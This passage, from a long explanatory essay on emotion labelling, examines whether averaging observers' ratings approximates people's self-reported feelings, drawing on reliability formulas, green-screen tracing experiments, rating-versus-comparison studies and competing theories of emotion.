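This is the expected correlation between the panel's mean and the mean of another panel of the same size and kind. The table uses invented values of 0.30 for r_so and 0.40 for r_oo.

| Observers | Panel reliability | Correlation of panel mean with self-report |
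|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Increasing the panel from 5 observers to 20 makes the label far more reproducible but only slightly closer to the self-report. Even with unlimited observers, the label's correlation with the self-report would level off at about 0.47, which means they would share only 22.5% of their variance.

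Real panels can already be at the limit of what averaging can achieve. In AMIGOS, the study of film viewers, the average of three annotators had a reliability of 0.98 for valence and a mean correlation of 0.44 with the viewers' self-ratings. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.98 gives a limit of about 0.44, so adding more annotators of the same kind would have barely raised the correlation. This estimate is approximate because the study used rank correlations and averaged them across viewers.

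Averaging helps more when observers agree less. In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of personality, Chinese social-network users' beliefs about how extraverted they seemed correlated at 0.17 with single readers' ratings and at 0.29 with the readers' average. The higher correlation doesn't mean any reader understood the users better.

The formula's main assumption, that observers are exchangeable, is sometimes reasonable. In the helpdesk study by Labat and colleagues, the three annotators' alphas with the customers had a standard deviation of 0.03, so no annotator agreed with the customers much more than the others did.

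The limit also applies to correlation with the self-report, not with the feeling. If the self-report had a reliability of 0.7, the limit of 0.47 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.57 with the stable part of what the person reports. That part could still include a lasting bias, and the panel may be measuring a different construct.

### Better agreement or different evidence?

Researchers can make a panel more reliable by adding raters or by removing those who disagree. Burmania, Abdelwahab and Busso (2016), in *Tradeoff Between Quality and Quantity of Emotional Annotations to Characterize Expressive Behaviors*, compared the two approaches on videos from the same collection of improvised scenes. They put Fleiss' kappa into the Spearman-Brown formula and called the result effective reliability. By this measure, ten raters with a kappa of 0.42 are as reliable as five with a kappa of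 0.60.

The strictest filter discarded ratings from workers whose answers had drifted from the group's. For panels of five, it raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.57 and effective reliability from 0.78 to 0.87. Using twenty unfiltered workers instead of five raised effective reliability to 0.94. But on the 514 videos that had a majority label in every condition, the larger panel changed only 36 labels, and emotion classifiers' accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 47.9%. The Spearman-Brown formula describes averages of numerical ratings, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

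Whether a filter brings the label closer to the self-report depends on which observers it removes. Suppose that r_so is 0.30 and a filter raises r_oo from 0.42 to 0.57. If the filter removes only random error, r_so also rises, to about 0.35. The limit stays at 0.46, and a small panel gets closer to it. But if the filter removes observers who noticed something the others missed, r_so may stay at 0.30 and the limit falls to 0.40, which makes the panel more reliable but further from the self-report.

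Adding a different kind of observer can do more than adding many similar ones. Broomell and Budescu explain that Hogarth showed new experts are more valuable when they lower the panel's average correlation. The mean of the five observers in the table has a correlation of 0.42 with the self-report, and a sixth observer of the same kind would leave it at 0.42. A friend who is no more accurate than the five, but whose ratings have a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs, would raise it to 0.46, about as much as adding fifteen more observers of the original kind. The friend must be about as accurate as the others for this to work.

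### Adding the self-report to the average

With the same invented correlations, including the self-report in the average does little to avoid the problem. The mean of one self-report and five observers' ratings correlates at 0.98 with the observers' mean and at 0.61 with the self-report, so the fused label is nearly the same as the observers' label alone.

These figures can be derived from the sum of the six standardised ratings, which has a variance of 17. Of this, 6 comes from the ratings themselves, 3 from the pairs that include the self-report and 8 from the pairs of observers. The sum's covariance with the self-report is 1 + 5 × 0.30, or 2.5, so their correlation is 2.5/√17, or 0.61. Its covariance with the observers' total is 14.5, and that total has a variance of 13, so their correlation is 14.5/√(17 × 13), or 0.98.

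The fused label's correlation of 0.61 with the self-report is higher than the panel's 0.42 only because the label includes the self-report, so it is not evidence that the observers have become better at recognising what the person felt. Adding observers makes the label more reliable but dilutes the self-report. With twenty observers, the label's correlation with the self-report drops to 0.51, even though the observers' own mean moves slightly closer to the self-report.

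A researcher could weight the self-report more heavily than the observer rating, but no weighting can make one number match both when they differ. At the first moment in the opening example, equal weights for the person and the panel would give 2.6, which is 1.6 points from each.

### Matching the panel but not the person

Suppose a model learns exactly what observers have in common and none of their individual errors. With the correlations in the table, its predictions would correlate at 0.88 with the mean of five observers, which is the square root of the panel's reliability of 0.77. A sixth observer's ratings would correlate at only 0.55 with that mean, because they contain that observer's own errors. The model would therefore match the panel much better than a person does, but its predictions would correlate at only 0.47 with the self-report.

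Another model could match the panel equally well but match the self-reports more or less closely. If a model's ratings correlate at 0.88 with the panel's, and the panel's correlate at 0.42 with the self-reports, the correlation between the model's ratings and the self-reports could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.80. Researchers can only find the actual value by comparing the model with self-reports directly.

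Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, compared GPT-4's ratings of emotion with people's. Both rated the main character's feelings in 200 short stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions. Across the stories, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.96 for valence and 0.85 for arousal. But the characters were fictional, so these correlations don't measure agreement with felt emotion. On texts that both the writers and outside readers had labelled, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the readers than with the writers. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer one that matches average ratings equally well would still need to be tested against both writers' and readers' labels.

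### When is averaging the right choice?

Averaging observers is the right choice when the researcher wants to know how people in general perceive someone. A company choosing a recorded voice for train announcements needs to know how passengers will hear it, not what the speaker felt in the studio. If the target is the average judgment of all passengers, and the listeners are a random sample of them, c is zero by definition. The expected squared error is then s²/k, and every extra listener reduces it. Five students from one laboratory are not a random sample of passengers, and they may share habits that passengers lack.

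Averaging can also reduce random error in a person's ratings of their own emotion if they rate the same recording several times. But a mistaken belief about what they felt may affect every rating, and the resulting error would remain in the average.

A mean can mislead even when the target is perceived emotion. If half the listeners rate a voice 1 for pleasantness and the other half rate it 5, the mean is 3, which none of them chose. A company that saw only the mean would think the voice was neutral.

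For felt emotion, averaging the observers' ratings can still be useful if the self-report stays separate. Researchers can calculate the fused label of 3.67 from the person's rating of 1 and the five observers' mean of 4.2, but they can't recover those two numbers from 3.67 alone.

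## Can a fused label be checked where the truth is known?

Researchers have no true value of a person's feelings to compare the observers' average with, so they can't measure the errors that observers share. They can measure such errors for something simpler whose true value is known, such as the colour of a screen. A computer sets the colour, and several people trace it while they watch. The researchers then fuse the traces as they would for emotion and compare the result with the true signal. A fusion method that fails this test is unlikely to do better on emotion.

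### Tracing a shade of green

*A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations* (Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan, 2018) describes an experiment in which ten people watched two videos of a plain green screen and continuously rated the intensity of the green from 0 to 1. The colour sometimes stayed constant in the first video, which lasted 267 seconds, but changed throughout the second, which lasted 178 seconds. Booth and colleagues corrected the ratings for reaction lag and averaged them. The average had a Pearson correlation with the true intensity of 0.906 for the first video and 0.969 for the second.

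A correlation of 0.906 is high, but it leaves 18% of the variance unexplained in a task where everyone could see the right answer. This is partly because many annotators made the same two mistakes, which *People make mistakes* (Booth and Narayanan, 2024) describes. They moved the slider too far when the colour changed, and they also moved it when the colour was constant, perhaps because they noticed that their earlier value was wrong.

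If most annotators overshoot a change and then drift back, averaging their ratings keeps both mistakes. Suppose the green level rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and stays there, but most annotators push the slider to 0.7 and ease it back over the next ten seconds. Their average will show a peak and a decline that never happened. Adding more annotators would only make the false peak smoother. In an arousal label, the same shape would look like a burst of excitement that faded.

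*Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* tested a more elaborate fusion method, which treats each trace as a distorted copy of one hidden signal, but it did not solve the problem. The fused label's correlation with the true intensity was 0.903 for the first video, slightly below the simple average's, and 0.975 for the second.

Booth and colleagues instead corrected the average by having people compare parts of it. They picked out the stretches where the averaged trace was nearly flat and asked people which stretches in each group of three were more alike. A program then placed every stretch on a line so that the distances between them fitted the answers as well as possible, a technique called ordinal embedding. Finally, they shifted the flat stretches of the average to these positions and adjusted the slopes between them to fit.

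The correction raised the correlation with the true intensity from 0.906 to 0.967 for the first video, which cut the unexplained variance from 18% to 6%. For the second video, the correlation rose from 0.969 to 0.988. The first video's Spearman (rank) correlation fell slightly, from 0.946 to 0.939, so the correction improved the spacing of its values but not their order.

Comparisons can also replace the traces. For *Generating Labels*, 170 crowdworkers made about 47,000 comparisons between single frames of the first video, and the embedding of their answers correlated at 0.975 with the true intensity. For the second video, about 14,000 comparisons gave a correlation of 0.971, hardly better than the average's 0.969. This method has no reaction lag to correct, but it cannot recover the scale, so the comparisons might show that one frame was greener than another without showing whether either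 was very green.

### Agreement about direction

The green-screen results suggest that people trace the direction of a change more reliably than the level it reaches. Booth and Narayanan (2020), in *Fifty Shades of Green*, turned this idea into an agreement measure called signed differential agreement (SDA). At each step, it checks whether two traces both rose, both fell or both stayed flat:

SDA = (steps in the same direction − steps in different directions) / total steps

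SDA runs from −1 to 1. Suppose one annotator gives 1, 5, 4, 5 and 4, and another gives 4, 5, 1, 2 and 1. Both traces go up, down, up and down, so the SDA is 1, although the Pearson correlation is −0.20. If annotators use the scale inconsistently but notice the same changes, SDA is more informative than the correlation.

SDA's formula also has weaknesses. It counts a tiny movement the same as a huge one, and it does not correct for chance. If two annotators each move during a different 10% of the steps and hold still otherwise, they never agree on a change, yet their SDA is 0.6. Like ranking, SDA ignores real differences in level.

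### Violence in five films

Booth and Narayanan's 2024 study applied these ideas to violence in films, which has no exact true value but does have published ratings. They chose five Hollywood films, one for each level of violence on the five-point scale used by the reviewing organisation Common Sense Media. The films ranged from *The Hustle* to *Rambo: Last Blood*. They cut each film into clips of about ten minutes, and ten crowdworkers per clip traced how violent it seemed. The new method turned these traces into a label in six steps:

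1. **Select annotators.** After aligning each pair of traces in time, Booth and Narayanan calculated their SDA. They used these values to divide the annotators of each clip into two groups and kept the group that agreed better. For one clip from *The Hustle*, this left three of the ten.
2. **Simplify the traces.** They approximated each remaining trace with alternating flat and sloping lines.
3. **Vote on the trend.** For each second, every annotator's simplified trace counted as a vote for "rising", "falling" or "constant", and the majority won.
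4. **Compare the constant stretches.** They cut out the parts of the films where "constant" had won. New crowdworkers saw two of these excerpts at a time and chose the less violent one. Booth and Narayanan collected 20,000 of the 53,301 possible comparisons, stopping when another 5,000 barely changed the result.
5. **Place the excerpts on a scale.** Ordinal embedding gave each excerpt a number that fitted the comparisons as well as possible.
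6. **Rebuild the trace.** Each constant stretch received its excerpt's number, and straight lines joined the stretches.

As a baseline, Booth and Narayanan averaged the aligned traces of the same selected annotators. They then reduced each film to one number and compared the order of the five films with the order of their published ratings. When they used each film's maximum, the Spearman correlation was 0.95 for the new method and 0.15 for the average. The new method also did better when they used the minimum, mean, median or sum.

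The average did badly partly because annotators gave every film some ratings near the top of the scale, although the instructions reserved the top for extreme violence. An annotator who had seen only ten minutes of a mild comedy may have treated its worst moment as extreme. The new crowdworkers could less easily make this mistake because they compared excerpts from different films directly.

This is also why the study does not show that comparing is better than rating. The new method used 20,000 extra judgements, many of them between films, and the average used none. A fairer test would have the new crowdworkers also rate the same excerpts on an ordinary scale, and would use the same number of judgements for both methods.

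Five films are very few for a rank correlation. Swapping two neighbouring films in a perfect order lowers the correlation by 0.1, and a random order would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. The published ratings are themselves judgements, and Booth and Narayanan do not know whether the reviewers rate a film by its most violent moment. A single rating per film also cannot show whether the new label rises and falls at the right times. The selected annotators' agreement was low or even negative for some clips, so there may have been no consensus about those changes to recover.

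### The case for comparing emotions

Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021), in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, argue that researchers should usually collect and analyse emotion labels as comparisons, such as "more excited than a moment ago". They draw on the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation level theory, in which people judge each experience against a baseline built from earlier ones. As the baseline shifts during a rating session, a person may use the same number for different levels of emotion, whereas a comparison makes the baseline explicit.

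Some of their evidence is strong. In experiments on emotional intensity, scales built from paired comparisons had alpha coefficients of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for direct numerical ratings. In studies of music, people found ranking songs by emotion easier than rating them, and their rankings were more consistent when they repeated the task.

Evidence from SEMAINE, a collection of recorded conversations, is harder to interpret. Annotators' continuous valence ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for each recording's average, but only 0.49 for the average size of a rise and 0.45 for the average size of a fall. Yannakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that numerical traces are unreliable when emotion changes. But annotators agreed very well about which recordings were more pleasant overall, and a label that recorded only changes would discard that information.

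They also cite a study in which players of a horror game traced their own tension while watching a recording of their play. Changes in the traces predicted the players' skin conductance better than the average level did. This is relevant to felt emotion because the players were reporting on themselves. However, Yannakakis and colleagues also write that a bodily change is only part of an emotion, and that treating it as ground truth for the whole would be a logical mistake. The study therefore does not show that changes in the traces track felt tension better than the average level does.

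Much of their remaining evidence for validity is that models predict comparisons more accurately than they predict numbers or classes. This may only mean that comparisons are easier to predict.

They also answer several objections:

- **Comparisons lose information about intensity.** They reply that numerical ratings add more noise than information, and that models trained on comparisons can still output an intensity.
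- **Results depend on what people compare.** They consider this an advantage, since people who give numbers also use a baseline but leave it hidden.
- **One person's worst moment may be mild by another's standards.** They suggest shared reference examples and checks of reliability. Reliability cannot settle this, however, because two people can order their own moments in the same way although one was much unhappier throughout.
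- **The number of comparisons grows too fast.** A thousand clips have 499,500 possible pairs. Algorithms can choose a useful subset, but even Booth and Narayanan's five films needed 20,000 comparisons.

Choosing which extracts to compare remains difficult because a long extract may contain several emotions, while a short one may lack the context people need to interpret it.

### Newer comparisons of the two approaches

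In the best controlled comparison of rating and ranking, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The same experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and also chose the better of two paintings. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality and received only one rating from each expert, but the comparisons still did better when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements.

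The comparisons alone could not produce a meaningful 1-to-5 score, so Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale using anchors, which were paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two ways of converting comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results with anchors, but the average gap between them nearly doubled without anchors.

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to emotion in videos. Fifteen volunteers rated the anchor videos for valence, arousal and dominance, and annotators placed 2,141 more videos on the same scales through comparisons. The annotators didn't have to use the scales directly, but the scales still come from averaged ratings.

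Comparisons also need a way to record ties. *PREFAB* (2026), which applies comparisons to people's reports of their own emotions, notes that annotators often judge two moments equal and have to invent a difference if they are forced to choose.

Whether models should learn levels or changes may depend on how researchers collected the traces. Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*, trained models on both. For viewers' engagement with video games, where annotators scrolled up or down on a scale with no limits, learning changes gave the best concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) and the best SDA. For arousal and valence in RECOLA, where annotators used a fixed scale from −1 to 1, learning changes was best only on SDA. SDA measures only the direction of change, so it favours models that learn changes.

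### From colours to feelings

A green-screen test can expose problems with how people trace a signal, such as lag, overshooting and inconsistent use of a scale. These problems probably affect emotion traces too, since annotators use the same kinds of sliders and wheels for both. When tracing emotion, annotators also have to decide what counts as the emotion, which they don't have to do with colour.

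*The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026) offers some evidence that this matters. Twenty people traced changes in colour and pitch, and five of them also traced engagement in gameplay videos, using the same software. Pinitas converted every trace into "up", "down" or "no change" and measured how often each annotator gave the most common answer. Annotators whose answers changed more often gave the most common answer more often for colour and pitch, but less often for engagement.

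Pinitas concludes that active annotators were responding to the same signal in the colour and pitch tasks but following their own ideas of engagement in the games. That is plausible, but the recordings differed in many other ways, and the engagement result comes from five people. The pattern could also depend on how often the majority reports a change. When most annotators report no change, anyone who reports one automatically disagrees with them.

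Researchers can screen annotators with tests that have known answers. *Knowing Your Annotator* reports that one-minute brightness and pitch tests predicted, with up to 80% accuracy, whether someone would rate engagement reliably. But engagement had no known value, so "reliable" meant close to the median of the other annotators. The tests therefore could not identify people likely to be right when the group was wrong.

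*Fusing annotations with majority vote triplet embeddings* (Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan, 2018) also judges fused labels differently when the truth is unknown. For signals with known values, it measures how far the labels are from the truth. For the emotion recordings in RECOLA, where that isn't possible, it judges the labels by how well they represent the annotations and how easily models can learn them. A label could do well on both criteria and still repeat a mistake that all the annotators made.

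Comparisons do not remove such mistakes either. Suppose a debater becomes more frightened during an argument but hides it better and better. Observers comparing an early moment with a late one may all say she looks calmer in the late one, and ordinal embedding would turn their answers into a consistent trace of falling fear. Researchers could ask her to compare the two moments herself, which would avoid the problem of how she uses a scale. But if she said her fear had risen, they would have nothing like the computer's record of the green screen to check her answer against.

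## Is there one emotional state for the label to describe?

In the green-screen tests, a computer set the colour, so a trace of it could be right or wrong. Whether the label "afraid" can be right or wrong in the same way depends on what an emotion is. According to *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024), most theorists agree that emotions involve feelings, behaviour and bodily reactions. They disagree about what connects the three, and so about what a label should describe when a debater reports terror but observers judge her to be calm.

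### Four accounts of emotion

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did much to develop, holds that a few emotions, such as anger, fear and disgust, each have their own evolved mechanism. The fear mechanism, when triggered, produces the feeling of fear, the wide eyes and the racing heart together. On this view, the debater was afraid if and only if this mechanism was active. Her report and the panel's ratings are both evidence of whether it was, and either could be wrong.

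Supporters of basic emotion theory attribute misleading displays to other processes, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces. A person may deliberately suppress an expression or follow a "display rule", a social norm about which emotions to show. The theory therefore gives a single label a clear meaning, but it doesn't justify averaging, because if the debater is following a rule against looking frightened, all the observers will make the same mistake.

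Klaus Scherer and other appraisal theorists hold that an emotion begins when a person evaluates an event, which sets off changes in several components. Mortillaro and Mehu (2015), in *Emotions*, list these as physiology, expression, motivation and subjective feeling. The feeling is the person's conscious representation of all the changes, and it lets them name their state.

On this account, the debater's report is evidence of her feeling, and the panel's ratings are mainly evidence of her expression. She may misdescribe the feeling, and the observers may miss a tremor in her voice. But both can be right even if the report and ratings differ, because she may have felt terrified and kept her face and voice calm. Anyone assigning a single label would have to specify which component it describes.

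Psychological constructionists such as James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett deny that fear has a mechanism of its own. Russell argues that feelings, facial movements and bodily changes can each occur alone, and that people use the word "fear" when enough of them together resemble a familiar pattern. Barrett argues that the brain uses concepts learned from experience to make sense of what is happening in the body, so the same pounding heart before a debate could become fear for one person and excitement for another.

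A self-report is then evidence of how the person made sense of their own state, and an observer's rating of how the observer made sense of what they saw. The debater could still be wrong about how unpleasant the moment felt, or misremember whether she experienced it as fear, and an observer could be wrong about either. But if she experienced the moment as excitement, there is no fear mechanism that could make "fear" the correct label.

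In a 2017 study, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner analysed what people reported feeling in response to 2,185 short videos and identified 27 categories of emotion, with gradual transitions between many of them. On this view, the debater may have been mostly afraid but also a little excited, so the correct label would be a profile of emotions and their strengths. Her report is evidence of the profile she experienced, and the panel's ratings are evidence of the one she conveyed. Either can omit an emotion or give it the wrong strength.

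A profile based on many people's answers can mislead, because a group in which some people feel only fear and others only excitement can look like one in which each person feels both.

In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and Clemmensen (2026) also object to single categories, but they recommend continuous scales such as valence and arousal. They found that annotators of IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations, agreed fully on the category for only about 20% of utterances. Utterances labelled "happy" also varied widely in arousal, which they take as a sign that the label covers different emotions. But people can be happy and calm or happy and excited, so "happy" may be correct in both cases, though incomplete.

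### Do feelings, behaviour and bodies change together?

Mauss and colleagues divide theories of emotion into two groups, using James Coan's example of a bear charging at someone in the wilderness. According to "latent" theories, which include basic emotion and appraisal theories, the bear activates fear, and fear produces the feeling, the flight and the racing heart. According to "emergent" theories such as Russell's, the bear poses several problems at once, the person's brain and body respond to each, and the person experiences the combination as fear. Someone who sees a bear in a zoo may feel what they call fear with hardly any bodily change, because they don't need to run.

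If a single mechanism produces all the responses, they should rise and fall together. In 2005, Mauss and other researchers tested this by showing 59 female US students a film clip with a sad scene between two amusing ones. The students used a dial to report their amusement and sadness from moment to moment, and trained coders used a dial to rate how much of each emotion the students showed. Sensors measured skin conductance and several signs of cardiovascular activity, including heart rate.

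For each student, the researchers compared pairs of traces at delays of up to ten seconds in either direction and kept the strongest correlation. The table shows the averages.

| Student's own report | Behaviour, as rated by coders | Skin conductance | Cardiovascular activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Sadness | 0.74 | −0.39 | 0.00 |

Reported feelings and visible behaviour were closely correlated. Since coders rated the behaviour, these correlations also measure agreement between self-reports and observers, and they are much higher than the 0.44 for valence among the film viewers in AMIGOS. The film shown to the students probably raised the correlations, because its switches between comedy and sadness caused large changes in both traces. Choosing the best delay for each student also raised them.

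The students' physiological responses matched their feelings less closely. Skin conductance tended to rise with amusement and fall with sadness, while cardiovascular activity had no average relation to sadness. The correlation between sadness and skin conductance averaged −0.39 across students, with a standard deviation of 0.61. That is too much variation for all the correlations to have been negative, so some students' skin conductance must have risen as they felt sadder.

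Mauss and colleagues combined this experiment with eight others that tracked people's responses over time, mostly while they watched films. The average correlation between feelings and behaviour was 0.49 across the five US studies that measured both. The US average for feelings and physiology was 0.28. A study in Cyprus found 0.30 for behaviour and 0.20 for physiology, and one in Japan found 0.30 and 0.53.

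Mauss and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because measurement error weakens correlations. But some of the studies used a method that can make them too high. They compared two traces at every delay from −10 to +10 seconds, kept the largest of the 21 correlations, and dropped any minus sign. The average of such values will be above zero even if the traces are unrelated. In the Japanese study, the correlation between reported arousal and skin conductance during a film chosen to provoke anger averaged −0.07 with the signs and 0.62 without them. During a supposedly neutral film of abstract shapes, the average without the signs was 0.60.

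The US average for physiology has the same problem. The three studies that dropped the signs have averages of 0.33, 0.37 and 0.43, while the other three have 0.09, 0.12 and 0.29. The studies with 0.33 and 0.37 also used the same participants. Dropping the sign can make sense, since one person's heart may reliably speed up during an emotion while another's slows down. But researchers then need to estimate how large a correlation the method produces by chance. They could do this by pairing traces at random, one of the comparisons Mauss and colleagues suggest.

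In a study of 160 women, feelings and behaviour matched less well when the women expected an audience. The average correlation was 0.49 while they watched a film alone, but 0.17 while they gave a stressful speech that they expected a friend and a panel of judges to watch later. Even for the film, individual women's correlations ranged from −0.72 to 0.92. A negative correlation means a woman looked more pleased as she felt worse, perhaps because she was hiding her feelings.

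In another study, pairs of strangers discussed an upsetting film, and the average correlation was only 0.13. The researchers had told some participants to suppress their emotions or think about the film differently, which may have lowered the correlation. Still, a conversation or a speech resembles the debates in K-EmoCon more than watching a film alone does.

These results contradict the simplest latent theory, in which one mechanism controls every response to the same degree in everyone. They also contradict the idea that feelings, behaviour and bodily changes are unrelated. But we cannot use them to choose between more moderate versions of the two views, as Mauss and colleagues recognise. A charging bear gives people reasons to feel afraid, look afraid and run, so these responses can occur together without a fear mechanism. Basic emotion theorists can explain a weak correlation by saying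 that people suppressed their expressions.

The component account fits the uneven results most easily because it treats each response as a separate source of information. In an Austrian study of 44 students who watched 15 film clips, the rate of skin-conductance responses correlated at 0.57 with how aroused the students felt, but at only 0.22 with how pleasant they felt. Skin conductance can therefore be useful evidence of one part of a feeling but poor evidence of another.

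Researchers have also not established a distinctive bodily pattern for each emotion. Mortillaro and Mehu describe the search for these patterns as inconclusive, although some pairs of emotions differ. Anger, for example, goes with higher diastolic blood pressure than fear. A sensor could detect that the debater was highly aroused, but not whether she was terrified or thrilled.

### Can observers infer an emotion from a face?

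Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of the facial expressions commonly associated with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They set four requirements for treating a scowl, for example, as a sign of anger. People must scowl often when they are angry (reliability) and rarely when they are not (specificity), and both patterns must hold across studies, situations and cultures (generalisability). Researchers must also show that the people they judge to be angry really are (validity).

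The review found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But none of the six emotions had an expression that was "sufficiently reliable and specific across contexts, individuals, and cultures" to diagnose it. People also smile when angry and scowl when confused or concentrating. The other half of the evidence, on how people interpret faces, led to a similar conclusion.

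Even high reliability and specificity would not be enough to infer anger from a scowl. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% for each as strong evidence. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, scowl in 80% of those (reliability), and don't scowl in 90% of the rest (specificity). They would scowl in 80 angry moments and 90 others, so an observer who took every scowl for anger would be wrong about more than half of the scowls. If people scowled in only 35% of angry moments, which Barrett and colleagues would call weak reliability, the observer would be wrong about 72% of the scowls.

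According to Barrett and colleagues, researchers have almost never tested whether facial movements are valid signs of emotion. Ideally, they would compare facial movements with objective measures of emotion that do not depend on anyone's report. The weak correlations between feelings and physiology show how hard such a measure would be to find. In practice, researchers usually check that a film or photograph has made people angry by asking them, so the evidence about faces also depends on self-reports.

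Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study in which Barrett's group examined faces posed by famous actors. The actors portrayed the same emotion in many different ways, and similar faces did not reliably portray the same emotion. The study concerns the emotions actors intended to portray, and skilled actors may avoid obvious expressions, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary people scowl when they feel angry.

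Some critics object that the review tests a theory few scientists hold. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro had written in 2017 that no facial or vocal pattern corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. Barrett and colleagues quote this statement and agree that few, if any, emotion scientists think every instance of anger looks the same. They are criticizing what they call the common view, which they find in children's books, security training and commercial software. The objection therefore answers criticism of basic emotion theorists, but not criticism of a company that sells software for detecting anger from scowls.

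Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues raised a different objection in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published alongside the review. They argued that tests of six emotions do not show what expressions can reveal in general, because people convey dozens of emotions and blends through their faces, voices and bodies. Barrett and colleagues had chosen the six because researchers had studied them most. The review's database search for facial expressions found over 700 entries for these emotions but fewer than 70 for a set that included love, shame and guilt.

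The critics have a point here. Barrett and colleagues also apply their conclusions to the other emotions that researchers have studied, yet they write that too few studies have measured spontaneous facial movements during those emotions to judge reliability or specificity. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to assume that these expressions are diagnostic, but it doesn't show that they aren't.

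The critics' point about voices and bodies also matters for observer ratings. The people who rated the student debates could hear what the speakers said and watch them over time, while many experiments on facial expressions use isolated photographs. The review is therefore strong evidence against relying on faces alone, but weaker evidence against ratings based on a whole conversation. Cowen and his co-authors would still need to show that the additional cues reveal what people feel, not just that observers agree about what the cues convey.

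### Does the person have the final say?

If we cannot determine what the debater felt from her body or face, her own word may seem decisive. Philosophers call this first-person authority. On this view, a feeling is how things seem to the person who has it, so an observer cannot discover that she really felt something else. Similarly, a doctor who finds no injury cannot conclude that the patient is free of pain. Mortillaro and Mehu are more cautious. They write that self-reports are probably the best way, and perhaps the only way, to learn how people consciously represent their emotions.

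This argument covers less than a ground-truth label would need. It applies most clearly when a person is paying attention to a current feeling, has suitable words for it and describes it honestly. It doesn't show that the debater knows better than observers whether her voice shook. Many self-reports in emotion datasets also depend on memory, which can be wrong.

People may even be wrong about a feeling they have now. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes sincerely checking whether he is angry about having to do the dishes again. He concludes that he isn't, but his wife can see the anger in his face, and he thinks she is right. A defender of first-person authority could reply that he showed anger without feeling it, which the component account allows. Watching his face more closely would not settle whether he felt angry, since his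 face would look the same either way.

Some people say they feel "bad" when others would say angry, sad or afraid. They may have distinct feelings but lack the words for them, or their feelings may be as vague as their description. If the feelings are vague, asking them to choose between "angry" and "sad" produces a label that is more precise than the feeling. Mortillaro and Mehu recommend letting people answer "no emotion" or supply their own word, which at least avoids forcing them into a category.

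People differ in how closely their reported feelings match changes in their bodies. In one of the studies that Mauss and colleagues review, reported feelings matched changes in heartbeat most closely in experienced meditators, less closely in dancers, and least closely in people with neither kind of training. In another, which included 279 US adults, people who said they were good at describing their experiences had a somewhat closer match between negative feelings and heart rate, with a correlation of 0.25. People with a closer match may be better at noticing their feelings, but their feelings and bodies may also be more closely connected in the first place.

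None of this justifies using the observers' ratings to overrule the debater's report of terror. A researcher would need evidence about that report in particular, for example that she had misread the scale or gave a different answer when asked again. Five strangers' ratings of her face as calm don't provide that evidence, because a terrified person who hides it well would look calm too.

### Missing, divided or hidden

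Researchers who doubt that emotion has a ground truth may mean that no emotional state exists, that the state has several parts, or that nobody can observe it directly. Each claim has different consequences for a fused label.

If no emotional state exists, a fused label can describe only people's answers. Kossaifi and colleagues come close to denying that the state exists when they write that there is no truth about a subjective feeling. But a feeling can be subjective and still be a fact about someone, as a headache is. Psychological construction doesn't support denying the state either. A person who experiences a pounding heart as fear is in a real state, even if no fear mechanism produced it.

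Disagreement between observers is weak evidence that an emotional state doesn't exist. Larsen and colleagues argue that annotators' disagreements, along with the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, challenge the idea of a single ground truth. But people also disagree when they guess a stranger's age, even though the stranger has an exact age. The lack of an agreed definition is a better argument against a single ground truth, because researchers who define fear differently may be looking for different states.

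The evidence on feelings, behaviour and physiology better supports the claim that an emotion has several parts. If that claim is correct, "terrified" can be the right label for the debater's feeling and "calm" the right one for her expression. Their average, "slightly nervous", would describe neither. A researcher could still define a score for the whole episode, but would have to justify each part's weight.

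Park and colleagues write that emotions may have no ground truth because the process that produces them is hidden even from the person feeling them. That suggests nobody can observe the emotional state directly, but the state could still exist, just as people had fevers before anyone could measure body temperature. If several reports are imperfect evidence of the same hidden state, combining them can make sense.

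An emotion can also have several parts, some visible to others, like the debater's facial expression, and some hidden, like her feeling. Combining several of her own reports might improve the estimate of that feeling. Adding the panel's ratings would help only to the extent that her face and voice revealed it, and people's behaviour seems to reveal least when they know that others are watching.

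## When does measurement theory allow several reports to be combined?

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has several ways to check whether a debater's report and a panel's ratings are evidence of the same hidden state. Clinical psychologists have faced this problem for decades, because children, parents and teachers often disagree about how a child is doing.

### What is a true score?

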